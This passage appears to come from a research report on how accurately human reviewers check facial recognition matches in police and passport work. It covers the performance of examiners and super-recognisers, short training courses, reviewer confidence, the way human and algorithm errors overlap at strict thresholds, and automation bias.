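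All three groups had a criterion close to zero, so the examiners did better because they told faces apart more accurately, not because they were more cautious. They missed the applicant as often as the other groups did, but chose the wrong face much less often. On lists without the applicant, their error rate was about 25 percentage points lower than the untrained group's.

Seven people are too few to measure this advantage precisely. The examiners' scores varied so much that the true average for such specialists could plausibly lie between 53 and 85 percent. White and colleagues also couldn't separate the effects of training and talent. The office did not formally select its examiners for ability, but people who were good at the work may have been more likely to stay.

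White and colleagues conclude that a complete system, including its reviewers, may be about half as accurate as tests of the software alone suggest. This figure is rough because it combines accuracy on two tasks, finding the applicant and rejecting a list of strangers, and a working system produces far more lists of strangers than the experiment did.

### Why a list is harder than a pair

In earlier experiments with line-ups of ten photographs, viewers made errors about 30 percent of the time, well below the rate on the passport lists. The photographs in those experiments were all taken on the same day, whereas the passport pictures were taken years apart. But ageing can explain errors only on lists that contain an older picture of the applicant. White and colleagues therefore attribute the errors on the other lists to how closely the strangers resemble the applicant. The software picked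 look-alikes from over a million people, while the earlier researchers picked them by hand from a small collection.

A list also gives the reviewer more chances to be wrong. If a reviewer would wrongly accept 5 percent of look-alikes when judging them one at a time, and the judgements were independent, the gallery formula gives a 34 percent chance of at least one false acceptance on a list of eight strangers, and a 92 percent chance on the 50 candidates that a PND search can return. Real reviewers should do better, because they normally choose only the best candidate and because candidates further down the list look less like the probe. Even so, an error rate from a test with pairs is too optimistic for an operator who works through a long list.

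A list, unlike a pair, also lets the reviewer pick the wrong person when the right one is present. That single decision misses the true match and points the police to somebody else.

### Examiners and super-recognisers

The best reviewers are either trained examiners or super-recognisers. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023) compared the two groups in the laboratory and then on real proficiency-test material. On the passport lists from White and colleagues' second experiment, seven super-recognisers scored 76 percent and the examiners scored 69 percent, but the difference was not significant.

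Super-recognisers were very accurate after seeing a pair of faces for only two seconds. Examiners did no better than students at two seconds, and outperformed them only when given 30. Towler and colleagues attribute this difference in speed to method, since examiners compare features one by one while super-recognisers seem to rely on the fast process everyone uses to recognise a friend.

The larger comparison used a 2018 test that the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes ran for practitioners. It had 20 pairs of front-facing photographs, 13 of the same person and seven of different people. The organisers had sent some of the photographs through WhatsApp or scanned them to imitate casework. Participants rated each pair from −5, extremely strong support for different people, to 5, extremely strong support for the same person, with 0 for inconclusive. Examiners had two months and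 could use their usual tools.

Towler and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen same-person pair gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen pair of different people, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 50 percent, and 106 novices scored 76.2 percent.

| | 16 examiners | 37 super-recognisers |
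|---|---|---|
| AUC | 91.0% | 88.0% |
| Average time spent on the 20 pairs | 8.7 hours | 1.1 hours |
| Ratings of "inconclusive" | 9.1% | 0.3% |
| Criterion (*c*) | −0.10 | −1.08 |
| Share of errors that were confident "same person" ratings (4 or 5) | 0% | 31.8% |

The difference in AUC is not statistically significant, and ten facial recognition algorithms did about as well, at 87.6 percent. But AUC depends only on how a person ranks the pairs, so it does not measure a tendency to answer "same". The super-recognisers had a strong tendency to do so, and nearly a third of their errors were confident judgements that two different people were the same person. The examiners made no such errors. They were also more likely to answer "inconclusive" on the pairs that super-recognisers tended to get wrong, which suggests that they recognised the difficult cases.

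The zero in the table is based on only 112 ratings, from sixteen examiners who each rated the same seven pairs of different people. Under the 3/*n* rule, which also set the limit for the new police algorithm, the true rate of confident false acceptances could be as high as 2.7 percent, or higher because the ratings all concern the same seven pairs. Human experts had also judged the photographs suitable for comparison, which is not true of many CCTV stills.

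Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, also found that the two groups answer in different styles. Examiners used all of a seven-point scale and agreed with each other more, while super-recognisers' answers clustered at the confident ends.

Police work alone does not seem to correct the tendency to answer "same". The super-recognisers in Towler and colleagues' sample who worked for a police force leaned towards "same" even more than the civilians did. The researchers suggest using super-recognisers to screen candidate lists, where speed matters and further investigation can quickly rule out a false match, and leaving evidence for court to examiners. This arrangement works only if the investigator actually looks for other evidence.

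### Differences within a group

An organisation's choice of reviewer can matter more than the reviewer's job title. Among the passport staff whom White and colleagues tested, individual scores ranged from 20 to 85 percent. Accuracy was unrelated to time in the job, which ranged from two months to 26 years. Robertson and colleagues describe another group of passport officers, who scored between 70 and 100 percent when matching live faces to photographs. Longer service again made no difference.

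Because people vary in this way, employers can improve accuracy fairly cheaply by testing them and assigning the best ones to the work. Robertson and colleagues tested four members of the Metropolitan Police's super-recogniser team, whom the force had picked with an undisclosed memory test. The four averaged 95.8 percent on the Glasgow test and 90.3 percent on the Models test, far above the usual scores.

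Until recently, most of the evidence came from civilians looking at researchers' photographs. Ramon and Vowels (2026), in *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement*, used authentic police images. The researchers invited almost 18,000 Berlin police officers in 2021, and 270 completed three laboratory tests and five subtests with the police material. The 68 who counted as super-recognisers on the laboratory tests did better on every police subtest, with advantages ranging from modest (0.42 standard deviations) to large (1.34).

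The laboratory tests were less reliable for choosing individual officers. Some officers who failed to qualify as super-recognisers did very well on the police images, and those who did qualify had different strengths. Ramon and Vowels used a machine learning model to predict from the police subtests who had qualified, and its balanced accuracy was 65 percent, where chance is 50. They recommend choosing officers by their results on tasks like those the officers will do. Ramon helped to develop the Berlin test and advises the Berlin police, so she has an interest in that conclusion, but the researchers have published the officers' anonymised scores for others to check.

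Being classed as a super-recogniser does not guarantee good performance on a new task. Only four of Bobak and colleagues' seven super-recognisers had significantly higher sensitivity than ordinary viewers on the line-ups. When all seven had to remember 20 faces and spot them in dim video clips 20 minutes later, they were right 67 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for ordinary viewers.

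### Faces of another race

People are usually worse at recognizing faces of a race other than their own, which psychologists call the other-race effect. *Two Factors in Face Recognition* reports a *d'* of 2.66 for own-race faces and 2.40 for other-race faces. These scores correspond to error rates of about 9 percent and 12 percent for someone with no bias toward either answer. This gap is much smaller than the one between familiar and unfamiliar faces.

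The race of a face can also affect how readily a viewer claims to recognise it. In *Spotting missing or wanted people* (2024), participants in a memory test were worse at distinguishing faces they had seen from ones they had not when the faces were Indian rather than Caucasian. They were also readier to say that they had seen an Indian face before. If reviewers compare photographs in the same way, both tendencies would increase false acceptances. Memory tests are an imperfect guide to reviewers' work because reviewers can see both faces at once, but White and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the effect also occurs in matching.

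White and colleagues' own results showed the opposite. Viewers got 52.3 percent of the lists right for non-Caucasian applicants and 48.1 percent for Caucasian ones, and this pattern did not differ significantly between officers, examiners and untrained people. White and colleagues suggest that the software caused this. About three quarters of Australian passport holders are Caucasian, so the software had many more people to choose from when picking close look-alikes for a Caucasian applicant. They had not planned this comparison, and the explanation is uncertain, but the result shows that the make-up of the gallery can outweigh the viewer's own difficulty.

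Laboratory studies of the other-race effect therefore do not settle whether PND reviewers reduce or increase the algorithm's bias. A reviewer who finds Black or Asian faces harder to tell apart would be worse at rejecting the extra false matches that the algorithm returns for those groups at some thresholds. A reviewer of the same race as the person in the probe might do better. Only testing PND operators on PND lists would show which effect dominates.

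### What short training changes

Organisations usually respond to reviewers' errors with a training course. According to *When experience does not promote expertise* (2021), these courses last from one hour to five days, and most are not based on research. The course for PND users in Scotland lasts two days.

In 2019, Towler and colleagues studied 11 training courses from police forces, border agencies, passport offices and a biometrics company. All taught facial anatomy and told trainees to compare faces feature by feature. Only two mentioned error rates. The researchers then tested people before and after four of the courses, and compared them with people who had received other training.

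Two one-hour online courses did not make students more accurate. Neither did a half-day course for 204 staff of an Australian government agency, even though its teacher was experienced and the trainees did the work for a living. But 93 percent of these trainees believed they had improved, compared with 31 percent of people who had taken a course on conflict resolution instead.

A three-day course for a UK police service taught the examiners' method in more depth. Its trainees improved slightly on the Glasgow test, reaching 93 percent, but not on a test with pairs like those in their casework, such as a mugshot and a CCTV image. They scored 72 percent on that test after the course, while students given material already known to be ineffective scored 71 percent. The images in that test may have been too poor for a careful comparison of features to help.

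Instructions about facial features can also have mixed effects. *Feature instructions improve face-matching accuracy* (2018) reports no improvement with other-race faces, for which viewers' sensitivity (*d'*) was 1.75 before the instructions and 1.17 after them.

Talent alone may not explain examiners' expertise. Examiners train for much longer than three days, with mentors who give them feedback on their decisions, and their slower method produces a different pattern of performance from that of untrained people. Towler and colleagues consider mentoring and deliberate practice plausible causes of this expertise, but they did not test them. Neither a certificate from a short course nor the trainee's confidence afterwards is evidence that the trainee can match faces.

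### How far confidence can be trusted

*Confidence judgments are associated with face identification accuracy* (2022) found that people tend to be right more often on the face pairs they feel surer about, and Hahn and colleagues found that examiners and super-recognisers both showed insight into their own accuracy. So an operator's uncertainty about a candidate is useful information for the investigator.

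Comparing the confidence of two people is less safe. The training studies show that people know little about their own ability with faces and tend to overestimate it. The same rating can also mean different things from different reviewers. In the European proficiency test, examiners were never wrong when they gave a 4 or 5 for "same person", but such ratings made up almost a third of the super-recognisers' errors. This is compatible with Hahn and colleagues' finding, because confidence can rise with accuracy overall even if some of the most confident answers are wrong.

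*Masked face matching benefits from isolated facial features* (2025) reports that the few studies of confidence in face matching found it a good guide to accuracy when pairs showing the same person and pairs showing different people were equally common. That is seldom true of police searches. *Masked and elusive* (2026) tested people who compared a video with a photograph, and found that their confidence tracked accuracy when the whole face was visible, but less closely when the person wore a mask. A reviewer's confidence may therefore be least useful with covered or blurred faces, where mistakes are most likely.

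## Why reviewers miss the errors that algorithms make

A reviewer's score on a face-matching test does not show how many of the software's false matches that reviewer will catch. The software wrongly matches only a tiny fraction of all possible pairs of strangers, and most of those pairs look alike to people too.

### Multiplying the two error rates

The simplest way to estimate how often a reviewed search goes wrong is to multiply the machine's error rate by the reviewer's. Suppose an algorithm wrongly matches one pair of strangers in 100,000. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* puts the average person's error rate with unfamiliar faces at 10 to 30 percent, depending on the test. At 20 percent, the estimate is one uncaught error in 500,000 comparisons.

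That calculation assumes that reviewers are as good with the pairs that fooled the machine as with any others. The correct expression is

P(both wrong) = P(machine wrong) × P(reviewer wrong, given that the machine was wrong)

The second term is usually higher than the reviewer's error rate over all pairs, because the machine's false matches are mostly look-alikes.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 pairs of strangers are look-alikes. A reviewer wrongly accepts 20 of the look-alike pairs as the same person and none of the other pairs, an error rate of 0.2 percent of all pairs. An algorithm accepts 10 of the look-alike pairs and none of the others, an error rate of 0.1 percent. Multiplying the two rates gives an expected 0.02 pairs on which both are wrong. But the reviewer gets a fifth of the look-alikes wrong, so will accept about two of the algorithm's 10 false matches, a hundred times as many as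 predicted.

The reviewer in this example never saw the machine's answer, so the errors coincide only because some pairs are hard for both. A reviewer who does see the answer may also be more likely to agree with it, a separate problem called automation bias.

The figure of 10 to 30 percent comes from tests in which researchers deliberately used similar faces, since almost anyone can tell a teenage girl from an old man. It therefore isn't the error rate for random strangers either. The formula requires the reviewer's error rate on the false matches that one algorithm returns at one threshold, so the figure could be too high or too low for a particular search.

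The chance that a reviewer accepts a stranger from a long candidate list also depends on how often the reviewer wrongly accepts any one candidate. *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, puts the chance at about 40 percent for a list of 50 strangers and a reviewer who wrongly accepts 1 percent of candidates. If the reviewer wrongly accepted 3 percent, the chance would be 78 percent.

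### A test with the false matches of four algorithms

Barragan, Howard and colleagues predicted in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (2022) that false matches from commercial algorithms on secure settings would be rare but much harder for people to detect. Howard and Sirotin, both from that team, later tested this prediction with Edakoth and colleagues, with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security.

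The researchers used four commercial algorithms to compare passport-style photographs of 2,087 people. For each algorithm, they found the thresholds at which it wrongly matched one in 1,000, one in 10,000, one in 100,000 and one in a million pairs of different people. These four thresholds mark the edges of three ranges of similarity scores. From each range, the researchers took the three highest-scoring pairs of different people. They added the three true matches with the lowest scores above the strictest threshold, for a total of 12 pairs per algorithm.

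The reviewers were 801 volunteers with no training in comparing faces. Each judged the 12 pairs from one algorithm on a tablet, one pair at a time, in random order. They had no time limit, and most finished within ten minutes. They answered on a seven-point scale from absolute certainty that the people were different to absolute certainty that they were the same, and the researchers counted "I am not sure" as "different". The reviewers did not see the algorithm's score or decision.

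| Range of false match rates | False matches that reviewers accepted | Sensitivity (*d'*) | Criterion (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 1.81 | 0.46 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | about 10% | 1.70 | 0.41 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million | 21% | 1.24 | 0.18 |

The 10 percent follows from the *d'* and *c* values in its row. Rearranging their formulas gives *z*(*F*) = −*c* − *d'*/2, where *F* is the share of false matches that reviewers accepted. For the middle range, this is −0.41 − 0.85 = −1.26, and 10.4 percent of a standard bell curve lies below that point. The same calculation reproduces the published figures for the other two ranges.

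Reviewers caught most of the machine's errors in every range, but false acceptances were about two and a half times as common in the strictest range as in the loosest. Most of the increase came between the middle and strictest ranges.

The paper incorrectly says that reviewers' detection rates "dropped by more than half" at the highest setting. Detection fell from 91.5 to 79 percent, a drop of about a seventh. The error rate more than doubled, as the paper correctly says elsewhere.

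Edakoth and colleagues also describe reviewers as less inclined to answer "different" in the strictest range, because *c* is lower there. The lower *c* is another effect of the rise in false acceptances, and probably does not mean that reviewers changed their standard. Reviewers did not know which range a pair came from, and the researchers used the same true matches to calculate *c* for all three ranges.

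Reviewers did worse on the true matches, accepting only 67 percent of them, although each algorithm had scored all of its true matches higher than all of its false ones. An algorithm set to its strictest threshold would have classified all 12 of its pairs correctly.

### One million comparisons of different people

These results show how many false matches both the machine and a reviewer would accept. Suppose an algorithm makes one million comparisons, each between images of two different people.

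With the threshold at a false match rate of one in 1,000, the algorithm returns 1,000 false matches. About 900 score in the loosest range, 90 in the middle range and nine in the strictest. One scores above all three ranges, where the researchers tested no false matches. Reviewers would accept about 77 of the 900 (8.5 percent), nine of the 90 and two of the nine, for a total of about 88.

With the threshold at one in 100,000, only 10 false matches remain. Nine are in the strictest range, and reviewers would accept about two of those nine. This estimate again excludes the one pair above that range.

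| False match rate at the threshold | False matches returned | False matches that survive review | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | about 88 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | about 11 | 11% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | about 2 | 21% |

From the first row to the last, the machine's errors fall 100-fold, but the errors that remain after review fall only about 45-fold. If reviewers always accepted the untested pair, about 89 errors would remain in the first row and about three in the last, a fall of roughly 30-fold.

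An agency that tested its reviewers at the loosest setting and then raised the threshold could easily assume that they would still accept 8.5 percent of false matches. It would expect them to accept fewer than one of the 10, when they would actually accept about two.

Raising the threshold is still worthwhile because it cuts the surviving errors from 88 to two. With good photographs, all four algorithms missed at most 1 percent of true matches at every threshold in the study, so moving from the first threshold to the last loses at most 1 percent of the true matches while removing 99 percent of the false ones. The reviewers removed between 79 and 91 percent of the false matches but also rejected a third of the true ones. Those true matches were unusually hard, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to the reviewers, but it suggests that human review is a poor substitute for a strict threshold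 when the images are good enough to allow one.

Blurred CCTV stills may not allow one, because a strict threshold would also remove many of the true matches.

### Equally accurate algorithms with different errors

The four algorithms, which the paper labels only A to D, had similar error rates on their own, but people found some algorithms' false matches easier to catch than others'. The rates in this table are calculated from the paper's *d'* and *c* values, as before.

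| Algorithm | False matches accepted, loosest range | False matches accepted, strictest range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 16% |
| B | 7% | 24% |
| C | 11% | 29% |
| D | 10% | 17% |

In the strictest range, the rates for A and D were significantly lower than those for B and C. In the middle range, the four rates did not differ significantly. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that some algorithms may rely on facial features that overlap more with the ones people use. That would make their mistakes harder for a person to see.

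They conclude that buyers should consider how well people can catch an algorithm's errors, as well as how many it makes. Current test standards don't help with this. The international standard for biometric testing, ISO/IEC 19795, does not cover human review of matches, and the guidelines from the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group treat the review as independent of the algorithm.

The recommendation makes sense, but the ranking of the four algorithms is weak evidence. Each rate in the table comes from about 200 people looking at the same three pairs. With that many people, it's fairly certain that they found C's three pairs harder than A's, but another three pairs might have reversed the order. A buyer would need many more pairs from each product to tell whether C's false matches are harder in general.

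The overall results have the same weakness to a lesser degree. Some pairs appeared in the sets for two or more algorithms, so the 21 percent figure is based on nine different pairs of faces and the 67 percent figure on six.

### How far the results apply to police searches

Edakoth and colleagues chose the most similar pairs in each range to estimate how badly reviewers might do. A typical false match from the same range should be easier to catch, so the totals of 88 and two are probably too high. The size of this effect probably differs across the ranges. Each algorithm made around 2.2 million comparisons, which would put about 2,000 pairs in the loosest range and about 20 in the strictest, so choosing the top three is a more extreme selection in the loosest range. The 8.5 percent may therefore overstate the usual error rate more than the 21 percent does, and reviewers' performance may decline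 more steeply than the table shows.

The mix of pairs may also have made the reviewers look better at rejecting false matches than they were. Three quarters of the pairs showed different people, which could have encouraged reviewers to answer "different". They would then have accepted fewer false matches and rejected more true ones.

Other conditions were easier than in police work. The volunteers judged single pairs of photographs, all sharp, evenly lit and taken from the front, whereas a PND operator often has a poor still and up to 50 candidates. Police reviewers also usually know that the software has rated a candidate as similar. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, found that people who saw a simulated system's answers often failed to correct its errors, even on pairs that more than 89 percent of people judge correctly without help.

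Edakoth and colleagues expect trained examiners to catch more than the 79 percent that their volunteers caught. White and colleagues' passport-list experiment supports this for specialist examiners, but not for ordinary passport officers.

Gallery size may matter most, because even the most similar strangers in a gallery of about 2,000 people may not be very similar. At a threshold of 0.80, the PND algorithm's test results imply a false match rate of roughly 1.5 in 10 million, which is stricter than any setting in the experiment. Edakoth and colleagues expect reviewers to do even worse at such settings. Their figures cannot be applied directly to the PND, because it runs an older algorithm whose errors may be easier to see. But the figures don't support the assumption that PND operators reject four false candidates out of five.

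### When people and algorithms err on different faces

Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo (2025) reached a much more hopeful result in *A Comparison of Human and Machine Learning Errors in Face Recognition*. They ran two well-known research models on 5,460 pairs of photographs. At least one model was wrong on 363 pairs (126 false matches and 237 missed matches). The researchers showed people online these 363 pairs and 180 pairs that both models had judged correctly. Three people judged each pair, one who described themselves as White, one as Black and one as Asian, and the average of their answers counted as the human decision.

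The human groups accepted only six of the 126 false matches, or 4.8 percent. They made no errors on the 90 pairs of different people that both models had judged correctly. If the six errors had been distributed at random among all 216 pairs of different people, the chance that all six would be on the machine's false matches is about 4 percent. So the overlap between human and machine errors is probably real, though six errors are few. The participants' confidence gives stronger evidence. They chose "No" less often and "Probably not" more often on the pairs that a model had falsely matched, a highly significant difference.

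The two models shared far more errors with each other than people shared with them. One model was wrong on 231 pairs and the other on 269. Both were wrong on 137 of the same pairs, compared with about 11 if their errors had been independent. Both had learned from the same collection of photographs, which may explain part of the overlap. A person can therefore be a more useful check on an algorithm than a second, similar algorithm.

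Differences between the two experiments could explain why one found 4.8 percent and the other up to 21 percent. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues set the threshold to treat both kinds of error as equally serious, and each model wrongly matched at least 1.3 percent of the pairs of different people. That is more than ten times the rate at the loosest threshold Edakoth and colleagues used, although the two collections of photographs are not directly comparable. A loose threshold lets through false matches that a person can easily reject. Some of the models' errors involved two people who seemed to differ in gender or ethnicity, and participants rejected these with more confidence. A commercial algorithm on a strict setting should make few such errors.

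Averaging three people's judgments also removes many individual mistakes, a protection that a single PND operator lacks. In the same experiment, error rates on faces of a single race ranged from 2 to 55 percent, depending on the race of the faces and of the participants.

Together, the studies suggest that human and machine errors overlap more as the threshold rises. Reviewers can easily correct the mistakes of a weak system or one with a low threshold, but the errors that remain at a high threshold mostly involve people who really do look alike. This is the most plausible reading of the evidence, but it needs a direct test because no study has yet followed one algorithm across the whole range of thresholds with the same reviewers.

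Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues also used the pattern of errors to decide which pairs people should review first. They began with pairs on which the two models disagreed and pairs whose scores were close to the threshold. Reviewing a tenth of all pairs in this order raised accuracy from 93.5 percent by about 3 percentage points, compared with 0.4 points without the ordering. The method corrected 98 false matches and 50 missed matches. But it leaves high-scoring false matches until last, and Edakoth and colleagues found that people are worst at catching those.

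### Missed matches

The overlap may be different for missed matches. Barragan and colleagues argued that people should find these easier to correct than false matches, because they can often see the cause, such as a traveller's mask or facial injury, and allow for it. They suspected that earlier studies had found people and algorithms did best together mainly because people corrected missed matches.

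Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues, however, found that people wrongly judged about 30 percent of the true pairs to show different people. These errors were concentrated on pairs that the models had also missed, and were even more common when both models had missed the pair. The volunteers in the experiment with commercial algorithms also rejected many true matches. A reviewer is likely to make the same mistake as the machine when two photographs of one person simply look different, though Barragan and colleagues may be right about masks and injuries.

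The question matters more at a border gate than in a police search, where the operator never sees the matches below the threshold.

### What a reviewer can see that an algorithm cannot

Algorithms tend to ignore scars and marks because they work from small pictures. The National Academies explain that current algorithms shrink a face to between 112 and 256 pixels on each side, which is too coarse to show pores or individual hairs. Someone with the original photographs may notice a mole or scar that appears in only one of them, which can be enough to rule out a match and even to tell identical twins apart. But this requires two sharp photographs and enough time to examine them. A blurred still of a man in a shop may show no more detail than the algorithm used.

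Without such details, people judge similarity much as algorithms do. *The influence of face recognition ability and race* (Dobolyi, Greenspan and colleagues, 2026) compared the judgements of about 4,000 people with those of commercial and open-source algorithms. The University of Notre Dame's *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?* reports that people and algorithms generally agreed on which faces were similar. People who were naturally good at recognising faces agreed with the algorithms at least 15 percent more often than others did.

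This complicates the case for choosing reviewers by talent. Organisations should still prefer talented reviewers because they make fewer mistakes. But if their similarity judgements are closer to the algorithm's, the mistakes they do make may coincide with its own more often. Their scores on an ordinary face-matching test could then overstate how much they would improve the whole system. Dobolyi and colleagues measured agreement about similarity, so a test on real false matches would be needed to confirm this.

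### Better algorithms leave harder errors

Early algorithms typically erred by missing a match, mainly because of turned heads, facial expressions or bad lighting. Modern algorithms handle such differences much better, and people can run them at stricter thresholds. The false matches that remain are between more similar faces.

Edakoth and colleagues cite an earlier study of candidate lists by Clothier, Michalski and colleagues (2024), *Are contemporary facial recognition algorithms making human facial comparison performance worse*, as evidence that newer algorithms can make the reviewer's task harder. They also compare their own pairs with the updated Glasgow Face Matching Test, whose designers used an open-source algorithm, expert reviewers and ratings from ordinary viewers to find suitable pairs. The pairs in the commercial algorithms' strictest range were harder than those in the test,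 although the test was meant to be demanding. People's sensitivity was 1.24 on the algorithms' pairs, compared with between 1.64 and 1.75 on the test. For a viewer who favours neither answer, the error rate rises from about 20 percent on the test to 27 percent on the algorithms' pairs.

The Home Office's planned switch to the Idemia algorithm will probably have the same effect. At a suitable threshold, PND operators should see far fewer wrong candidates, but the remaining ones are likely to look more like the person in the probe image. Operators' success at rejecting the old algorithm's wrong candidates will therefore be a poor guide to how well they reject the new one's.

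## How seeing the machine's answer changes the reviewer's judgement

When Edakoth and colleagues tested volunteers on real false matches, the volunteers judged each pair without knowing the algorithm's decision. Reviewers at work usually know it, which can change how they judge the same faces.

### Accepting a wrong answer and overruling a right one

A reviewer who knows the machine's answer can accept it when it is wrong. This is what people usually mean by automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine without enough independent checking. The reviewer can also overrule a correct answer, which automation researchers call disuse.

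Sensitivity (*d'*) and criterion (*c*) help explain why a reviewer accepts a wrong answer. Suppose a reviewer judges some pairs of faces with no label and others labelled "same person". The label could change the reviewer's sensitivity, which is how well they distinguish same-person pairs from different-person pairs, or their criterion, which is how much evidence they need before answering "same person".

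| | Same person, judged "same" | Different people, judged "same" | *d'* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 75% | 25% | 1.35 | 0 |
| Label lowers the reviewer's standard | 84% | 36% | 1.35 | −0.32 |
| Reviewer barely looks at the faces | 90% | 70% | 0.76 | −0.90 |

In the second row, the reviewer still examines the faces but needs less resemblance to answer "same". In the third, the reviewer mostly repeats the label and loses the ability to tell same-person pairs from different-person pairs. A stricter standard for answering "same" could correct the problem in the second row but not the one in the third.

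If the machine is more accurate than the reviewer, each correct answer that the reviewer overturns pulls their joint *d'* below the machine's own. This need not shift the criterion, because the reviewer may overturn "same" and "different" answers equally often.

### Labels that carry no information

In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked 376 paid volunteers in Maryland to judge 12 difficult pairs of faces on paper. They excluded 33 people who misjudged pairs of celebrities. One group saw no labels. The others saw a label on every pair, "same person" or "different people", which the researchers attributed to a computer or to another human. For each pair, half of these volunteers saw "same person" and half saw "different people", so the labels gave no information about the correct answer.

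| Label | Same person, judged "same" | Different people, judged "same" | *d'* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

False acceptances rose from 17 percent when the label was "different" to 25 percent when it was "same". The label clearly shifted the criterion, which is how readily people judged two faces to be the same person. The confidence intervals overlapped for *d'*, which measures sensitivity, or how well people distinguished matching from non-matching pairs. Howard and colleagues concluded that people still examined the faces but changed their standard for a match, contrary to Fysh and Bindemann's earlier suggestion that labels draw attention away from the faces. However, *d'* was lowest for pairs labelled "same", and overlapping intervals do not rule out a small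 loss of sensitivity.

On average, seeing the machine's answer moved ratings by 0.39 of a step on the seven-point answer scale. The paper's abstract describes the effect as a full step, for example from "not sure" to "somewhat certain" that the faces match, but that is true only near the middle of the scale.

Labels from a human had the same effect as labels from a computer, although 18 percent of volunteers said they did not trust other people to identify someone, compared with 8 percent who said this of computers. A colleague's earlier answer can therefore influence a reviewer, as a machine's can.

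### An aid more accurate than its users

A good algorithm's answers should help reviewers, unlike random labels. Carragher and Hancock tested this in five experiments with 608 people recruited online in the UK. Each person judged 84 pairs of faces alone and then another 84. In the second half, some people saw an answer from a simulated facial recognition system, and a control group saw a message that the system was offline. The real algorithm behind the simulation had judged every pair correctly, so the researchers added errors. In most of the experiments, they reversed its answers on the pairs closest to its threshold.

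| Aid | Accuracy of the aid alone | People alone | People with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| Label and similarity score | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| Label only | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| Label only, accuracy not disclosed | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| Wrong on pairs that people find easy | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| Wrong on pairs that people find hard | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% |
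| Label only | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| Label only, accuracy not disclosed | 54.8% | 76.0% | 75.0% |

Every accurate aid improved people's judgements, but no group using one did as well on average as the aid would have done alone. In the first experiment, the aid raised people's *d'* from 1.67 to 2.34, while the aid's own *d'* was 3.96. The criterion moved no more than in the control group, which makes sense because the aid was wrong equally often about pairs of the same person and pairs of different people.

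In the first experiment, the average person overruled the aid's correct answers more often than they accepted its wrong ones. The aid was wrong on two of the 84 pairs, so someone who copied every answer would have made two mistakes. The average person who used it made about 14. Even if two of those came from accepting the aid's errors, the other 12 or so came from overruling correct answers.

But the aid's wrong answers did influence people. Their accuracy fell by 15 percentage points on pairs of different people that the aid called the same, and by 5 points on pairs of the same person that it called different. These averages come from only two pairs of each kind. People using an aid whose errors were all on easy pairs were 82.9 percent accurate, well below the aid's own 90.5 percent. Carragher and Hancock had expected them to beat the aid by correcting those errors and following its other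 answers.

The aid that was right only 54.8 percent of the time did no significant harm, even when people had not learned how inaccurate it was. They seem to have noticed that its answers were unreliable and given them little weight.

### Trust in the system

If people lose accuracy mainly by overruling a good system, those who trust it more should do better with it. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024) first reanalysed data from 101 people in the earlier experiments. The aid had raised accuracy by 12.9 percentage points among those who said they would choose a computer's help if they did the task again, and by 5.6 points among those who preferred a human partner. But the researchers asked about this preference after the task, so people may have preferred the computer because it had just helped them.

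In one experiment, 160 people used an aid that was 95 percent accurate. Those who trusted automation more, relative to their confidence in themselves, gained more from the aid. On average, both those who trusted it and those who did not were less accurate than the aid, although a few people got every pair right.

More trust in the machine is useful only if the reviewer can spot its rare errors. When a system is right 95 percent of the time, people can raise their scores by agreeing with it more often, but a reviewer who agrees every time is no more accurate than the machine alone.

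### Time pressure

Reviewers of live alerts have little time, and reported targets for passport control are 40 to 70 seconds per traveller. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 online volunteers in the United States saw 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds each. After each pair disappeared, they gave a first answer, saw the answer of a simulated system they knew to be 92.3 percent accurate, and then gave a final answer.

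Average accuracy rose from 65.3 percent for first answers to 78.9 percent for final ones. People changed their decision on 17.7 percent of the pairs they had seen for two seconds and 14.8 percent of those they had seen for ten. The aid helped most on the two-second pairs, where first answers were least accurate.

On the six pairs that the system got wrong, people's final answers were less accurate than their first ones. Accuracy fell by 31 percent of its initial level when people viewed the pairs for ten seconds, and by about 45 percent when they viewed them for two or five seconds. The difference between viewing times was not statistically significant, but each person saw only two wrong answers for each viewing time, too few to show whether shorter viewing makes people accept more of the system's errors.

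As one would hope, people switched to the system's answer more often when they were unsure of their own. Those who had guessed switched on 30 percent of pairs when the system was right and 33 percent when it was wrong. For those who had felt certain, the figure was 6.7 percent in both cases. People therefore showed little sign of knowing when the system was wrong. The faces were no longer on the screen, so they could not look again, as a reviewer at a desk normally can.

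### Difficult faces and poor machines

People who can judge the faces themselves can also notice when a machine is inaccurate. Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo (2025), in *Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching*, recruited 320 people online in five European countries. Each judged 30 pairs of faces from either an easier or a harder set. Most participants then saw a machine's suggestion with its similarity score and could change their answer. The researchers created inaccurate machines by reversing the scores of a good one.

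| Accuracy of the machine | Easier pairs, before and after the suggestion | Harder pairs, before and after the suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 71% → 80% | 58% → 65% |
| 50% | 69% → 66% | 55% → 56% |
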